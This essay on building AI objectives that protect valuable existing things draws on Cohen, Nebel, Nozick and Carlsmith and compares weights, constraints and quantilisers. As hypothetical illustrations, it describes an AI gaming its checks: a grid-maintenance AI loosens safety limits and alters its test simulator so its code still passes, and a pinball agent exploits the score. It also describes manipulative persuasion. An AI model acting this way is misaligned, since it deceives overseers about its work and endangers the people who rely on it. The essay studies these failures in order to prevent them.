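Debating what the future should contain isn't much use if an AI destroys many of the options before the debate ends. An AI told to do as much good as possible could still do this. For example, it would have to clear an ancient forest if it could create something slightly better in its place.

### Valuing something without wanting more of it

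In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that valuing something often means respecting it or looking after it, rather than creating as much of it as possible. For example, a woman shows that she values friendship by being loyal to the friend she already has, not by betraying that friend to make three new ones.

An AI that scored a point for every friendship would spread a false rumour if it would end ten friendships in a town and start twelve others. Counting species has the same drawback, because an AI that had to keep the number from falling could let elephants die out and breed a new species of beetle to replace them.

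Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. G. A. Cohen was an Oxford philosopher and lifelong socialist, so this isn't the conservatism of political parties. As Nebel recounts in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2022), Cohen imagined somebody who happily destroys a fine statue because making a slightly better one requires it. Cohen thought this person mistreats the statue by seeing it as a mere container for beauty.

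Cohen gives three grounds for the bias but doesn't treat it as absolute, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes the essay. A thing can have value as the particular thing it is. It can also matter to someone because of their history with it, as a chipped teapot matters to a woman whose grandmother used it. And he thinks people should accept some things as given, instead of treating everything as material to shape.

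Nebel agrees that we should care about the statue and not only its beauty, but doubts that this makes the exchange wrong. If you lost a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana but acquired another of hers that you valued equally and for the same reason, it isn't obvious that you would have much to regret. Nobody has a reason to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available, or to preserve a sandcastle for ever. Nebel would base protection on concern for valuable things that events can be good or bad *for*. That clearly covers people and elephants, but it covers a statue only if something can be good or bad for it.

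Someone who judges actions only by their results can also explain most of Cohen's examples. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that they can count historical significance as valuable in itself, so a new statue, which has no history, may not be better than the old one. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) also argues that Cohen's own cases don't favour his thesis over ordinary ways of adding up value, though it offers a new case that does. But an AI would act differently depending on which explanation it followed. If it treats the statue's history as just another item in the total, it will still destroy the statue once it finds a replacement good enough to make up for the loss.

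### Persons and their rights

The strongest candidates for protection are people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treats their rights as *side constraints*, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, even when crossing them would achieve more of it. His reason is that people lead separate lives. A man who skips lunches to save for a holiday gets the holiday, but if others sacrifice him for their own benefit, he gets nothing in return, and society is not a larger being whose gain could make up for his loss.

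Suppose a mob will kill five innocent people unless a sheriff hangs an innocent man. The constraint forbids the hanging, so five innocent people die instead of one. If killing the innocent is so terrible, it seems odd to forbid the act that would make it rarer. Nozick replies that this objection treats rights as one more quantity to optimise, a "utilitarianism of rights", but the constraint exists because the innocent man isn't a resource for solving other people's problems. This reply will persuade few people who don't already believe in side constraints. Nozick also left open whether one may break a constraint to avert a moral catastrophe.

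An AI has a further reason to refuse to kill one person to save five, which even someone who only counts deaths should accept. If it were known to make that trade, anyone who wanted a rival dead could get the AI to kill them by threatening five strangers or inventing a threat. Suppose people report 100 such threats and ten are real. If the AI acted on all of them, it would kill 100 people and save 50. Unlike Nozick's argument, this one gets weaker as the AI gets better at telling which threats are real.

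### Wild nature

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on earth, who spends his final days destroying every living thing he can, painlessly if need be. Most readers think he does something wrong even though no other people remain for him to harm, so they seem to believe that nature matters apart from its use to humans.

The example combines several reasons to object, though. The last man kills deer and owls, and one can object to that for the animals' sake. A test of whether a species or a forest matters in itself would have the last man fell the last redwood after every other creature capable of feeling had died. Many people would still object, but probably with less confidence.

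The philosopher Oscar Horta challenges the idea that wild nature is good for the animals in it. Many species produce enormous numbers of young, nearly all of which die soon after birth, often by starving or being eaten. If a pair of cod produce a million eggs and the population is stable, about two of the offspring survive to breed. Even if only one in a thousand of the others lives long enough to suffer, there are about a thousand painful deaths for two adult fish. Horta concludes that suffering probably outweighs happiness in the wild, and that people should help wild animals where they can rather than admire the natural processes that kill them.

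Nobody knows whether a newly hatched cod can feel anything, so the total suffering could be far smaller than Horta fears. But his argument still counts against leaving nature alone in every respect. Several European countries have eliminated rabies in foxes by scattering bait that contains a vaccine, and the foxes otherwise live as they did before. An AI could do much more of this while keeping the animals wild. Redesigning whole food chains so that nothing eats anything else would be riskier, since a mistake could wipe out the animals the redesign was meant to help.

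Carlsmith's essay *On green* (2024) describes the attitude that makes people hesitate before such projects. He borrows the colour from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which green stands for nature, harmony and acceptance. A green person listens to a forest and learns from it before deciding whether to change it, and may leave it alone. Carlsmith thinks people who discuss AI risk often miss this attitude, because they picture every powerful agent as imposing its own plan on passive matter.

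Part of green is ordinary caution about breaking what we don't understand. An AI that completely understood a forest would no longer have that reason to hold back. If it should still hold back, green must also include something like Cohen's respect for what already exists. But green is a poor guide to dealing with something like smallpox, which a doctor should fight rather than accept.

### Works, languages and traditions

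When the last fluent speaker of a language dies, its jokes, songs and ways of telling a story are mostly lost, and a linguist with a dictionary can't fully restore them. An AI could invent many richer languages without making up for this loss, because none of them would be the language that the community's grandparents courted and quarrelled in.

A language stays alive only if people keep speaking it, however, and its speakers may not want to. Parents in a mountain village may want their children to grow up speaking the language of the capital, where the jobs are. Forcing them to keep the old language would treat the children as a means of preserving it. People may also want to give up customs, some of which, like binding girls' feet, were cruel. It therefore seems right to protect a tradition from outsiders who would destroy it, but not from its own members when they want to change it or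 leave.

Quigley (2024) explains in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* why the members' wishes matter so much. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, even things of no great value, and it hurts to lose them. This gives us a reason to favour an object that somebody is attached to over one that nobody is. That reason would protect the chipped teapot as well as the cathedral, but it is much weaker for a temple forgotten under the sand. It could also be dangerous as an AI's only rule, because the AI might first talk people out of their attachment to the cathedral and then knock it down.

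### People's power to run their own lives

Carlsmith observes that most ways of ranking whole worlds from better to worse cover everything, including what people do in their own homes. One of his characters, Jim, spends his evenings drunk in front of trashy television. An AI that maximised pleasure might calculate that Jim would enjoy Mozart more and put that on instead.

One reason to leave Jim alone is that deciding how to live is part of living well, so a perfect evening that somebody else arranged would lack something. Another is that the AI may have the wrong theory of a good life, and people's ability to ignore it is the best protection against that. But Jim may be an alcoholic who would one day be grateful to anyone who stopped him. Friends usually deal with this by telling him what they think and letting him decide. If an AI could search a thousand true remarks for the one that would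 make Jim pour away the whisky, though, advice would start to resemble control. Protecting his choices would then require limits on how the AI picks its words as well as on its use of force.

An AI can't protect this power by maximising it either. If it scored freedom by the number of options open to each person, it would have a reason to break up a convent, because the nuns' promise to obey reduces their options. Respecting the nuns means letting them keep their promise, or leave if they change their minds.

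### Giving protection a weight

The simplest way to build protection into an AI is to add it to the objective:

score = value of everything else + *w* if the forest is standing

Suppose the forest's weight, *w*, is 1,000 points. If clearing the land would gain 600 points, the AI leaves the forest standing. If the AI then invents a cheaper way to build and the gain rises to 1,500, it clears the forest, even though neither the forest nor anyone's feelings about it have changed. Any fixed weight protects the forest less and less as the AI improves, because a more capable AI can get more out of the same land.

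Cohen's bias has a similar weakness if it is turned into a numerical threshold. For example, a rule might let an AI replace a valued building only if the new one would be at least 20 per cent better. The rule would block a 1 per cent improvement. But twenty such improvements, each building on the last, add up to 22 per cent, so the AI could wait and propose them all together.

Making the weight infinite doesn't solve the problem, because even a tiny increase in the forest's chance of survival would then outweigh everything else combined. The AI would take resources from hospitals to guard the trees against lightning, and might lock up anyone who could cut them down.

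Weights are still the right tool when people are willing to trade one good for another. A city may reasonably give up a tennis court to build a clinic, and an AI that treated the court as sacred would serve the city badly.

### Constraints

A constraint forbids the AI to fell the forest, whatever the gain. It applies only to the AI's own conduct, so it gives the AI no reason to detain people who might fell the trees. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses this distinction. Its few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, restrict Claude's own actions without giving it the goal of preventing others from doing the same. One advantage is that Claude can always obey all of them at once by declining to act.

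Constraints cause trouble when the AI is unsure what its actions will do. Almost any action has a tiny chance of starting a forest fire. If the constraint forbids every such chance, the AI can do nothing. If it permits any action with a risk below one in a million, an AI that takes a million independent actions just under the limit has about a 63 per cent chance of starting a fire. The constraint therefore has to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each action.

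A more serious problem is that a strong optimiser searches for whatever the constraints left out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an imaginary AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages happen when safety equipment shuts part of the grid down, so the AI loosens the safety limits. It also alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. The next failure could be a catastrophic blackout. The engineers can forbid both tricks once they have thought of them, but there are far too many possible tricks to list in advance.

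Marklund and colleagues put a figure on this difficulty. They consider a very capable AI that maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes, and prove, under certain conditions, that the score is safe only if

information about what people want ≥ *K* ÷ *p*

where *K* grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and *p* measures how likely it is that a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome. If *K* is 4 bits and *p* is one in a billion, people would have to supply at least 4 billion bits. *K* itself could be vastly larger.

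The proof assumes that the AI can infer nothing about other outcomes from knowing how good one is. A second version lets the AI generalise within known groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real minds can generalise between groups, so someone who knows why a blackout is bad for a hospital doesn't need to be taught separately that poisoned water is bad. The result is therefore a good argument against relying on a list of prohibitions, but a weaker argument that any AI that cares about outcomes will lead to disaster.

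### Limiting how hard the AI optimises

Designers can also protect things that nobody thought to list by having the AI settle for less than the best plan it can find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes two such designs in its survey of safety methods. A *satisficer* takes the first action that scores above a threshold, and a *quantiliser* picks at random from the best few per cent of actions.

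A satisficer may reach its threshold by building a maximiser. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantiliser partly to avoid this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her work, which she presented the following year. A quantiliser starts from a range of ordinary actions, for example everything a person might do in its place, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random.

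In the earlier example, an AI gives an absurdly high score to one terrible plan out of 10,000. A maximiser that considers every plan is certain to choose that one. If all the plans are equally ordinary, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 chooses at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so its chance of choosing the terrible one is 1 in 100.

Taylor proved a general limit. Throwing away all but the best fraction *q* of actions, and scaling up the rest so that their probabilities again add up to 1, means dividing each probability by *q*. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, which gives

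expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour

If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some harm, a system with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of causing it. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. It could be the loss of a forest, a language or something that people haven't yet learned to value.

The limit is only as good as the ordinary behaviour it starts from. If the AI learns what is ordinary from today's poultry farmers, the quantiliser will go on keeping hens in crowded sheds. The limit therefore protects against strange harms but hardly at all against familiar ones. MIRI's answer to the worry about satisficers has the same weakness. A quantiliser is unlikely to build a maximiser while doing so is bizarre, but it will no longer be bizarre if engineers start building maximisers routinely.

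The limit also weakens with repetition. An AI that quantilises each step separately with *q* = 0.01 can make a particular sequence of two steps 10,000 times as likely as usual. A disastrous sequence with odds of one in a million could then happen once in 100 attempts, and with three steps there is no guarantee. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The AI can choose among whole plans instead, but that requires knowing which long plans are ordinary.

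Some tasks also require very rare actions. If only one in a billion of a researcher's possible actions would cure a cancer, a quantiliser needs a *q* of about one in a billion to have a good chance of finding it, which raises the limit on harm to a billion times the ordinary level.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies another condition, which is that the score must not leave out unlimited benefits. Suppose people's usual behaviour looks harmless on average only because rare, brilliant actions make up for frequent damage. If the score doesn't count the benefits of the brilliant actions, a quantiliser might discard them and keep the damaging ones.

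Carey tested quantilisers on three simple computer tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In the pinball game, a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table forever, which the designer is assumed not to want. In all three tasks, the maximisers scored highly on the stated objective but did badly at what the designer wanted. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers every time, but they clearly beat imitation of human players only at hopping and did slightly worse than imitation at the other two tasks. The theory guaranteed a result only for pinball.

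Developers of language models already use a related method, training the model to score well while penalising it for moving away from an earlier version that they trust more. A high enough score can outweigh this penalty. On the usual measure of this movement, always giving an answer that the trusted version would give once in a million times adds about 20 bits. If the penalty is one point per bit, a gain of 21 points is enough to outweigh it. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 would give that answer at most once in 10,000 times, whatever its score. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains why such training can produce high scores and poor real results even when the model has moved only a moderate distance. It proposes that the AI should ask for help when it is unsure what the trusted behaviour would be.

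More recent work looks for ways to keep the benefits of optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' law: under fairly mild conditions, even a very crude score can be useful if the AI pursues it gently enough. The AI achieves nothing if it doesn't optimise at all, and optimising too hard leads to catastrophe. Engineers would still have to find the safe level. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that optimises most of the time but suspends its optimising part when its own forecast of future reward falls below a set level. This happens in some situations full of "unknown unknowns", where experience may be a poor guide. No program can always work out whether the forecast has fallen that far, so a real system would have to approximate.

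Limits on an AI don't bind the company that uses it. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, warn that when a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more instead of keeping the savings. A modest AI that saved water on every farm could leave a river drier, because more farmers would find thirsty crops worth planting. O'Neill and colleagues want governments to cap the total use of resources and to aim for enough instead of endless growth. If enforced, a cap on the water farmers take would protect the river from both people and AI systems.

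These methods work best together. A few absolute constraints can protect people from murder and enslavement, because almost nobody wants the AI to weigh up exceptions to those. Weights are better for things like tennis courts, which can be traded off against other uses of the same resources. Only a limit on optimisation helps protect things that are missing from both the list of constraints and the list of weights.

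### Why favour what happens to exist?

The most obvious objection to this is that existing things came about by accident. If people had carved the better statue instead of Cohen's, a conservative would now be defending that one. Economists call a preference for things as they are *status quo bias*, and many regard it as a mistake.

Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that status quo bias can be fully rational. He begins with Coca-Cola, which replaced its classic recipe with the sweeter New Coke in 1985. Many tasters had preferred the new drink, but so many customers wanted the old one that the company soon brought it back. Nebel sees no plausible way to call these customers irrational if rationality means having preferences that fit together, since a person can consistently care about a thing partly because it has been in her life.

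Cohen's bias towards existing things covers only valuable ones, so it doesn't defend a crowded hen shed. The hens inside deserve protection as individuals, but a breed that grows too fast for its legs doesn't, and farmers could let it die out without wronging any bird. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid altogether the objection that such a bias protects bad things too, by arguing that certain features of a thing directly give us reason to conserve it. On that view, a cathedral deserves protection because of its own features, not because of a general preference for the way things are.

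The objection does succeed against any rule that preserves the present state of the world. In the twentieth century, a fungus from abroad killed nearly all the large chestnut trees in the eastern United States. An AI ordered to keep the forests as they are would have to stop anyone from bringing the chestnuts back. Nebel makes the same complaint about Cohen's principle. If Cohen's Oxford college, All Souls, became a Christian rock label, the principle would give some support to keeping the label and none to restoring the college. People who want to protect valuable things also need to be able to repair them, and to say which losses still count as damage after everyone has got used to them.

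Protecting a site also means that people can't build something better there. The loss would be tiny for a civilisation that could reach other stars. The earth catches so little of the sun's light that an AI could leave every forest, cathedral and village where it is and build its improvements elsewhere. The choice is harder while everyone lives on one planet. If the only valley suitable for a reservoir has an old village in it, the villagers want to stay and the city downstream needs water. No rule about existing things can settle how many people must need the water before the village should be moved.
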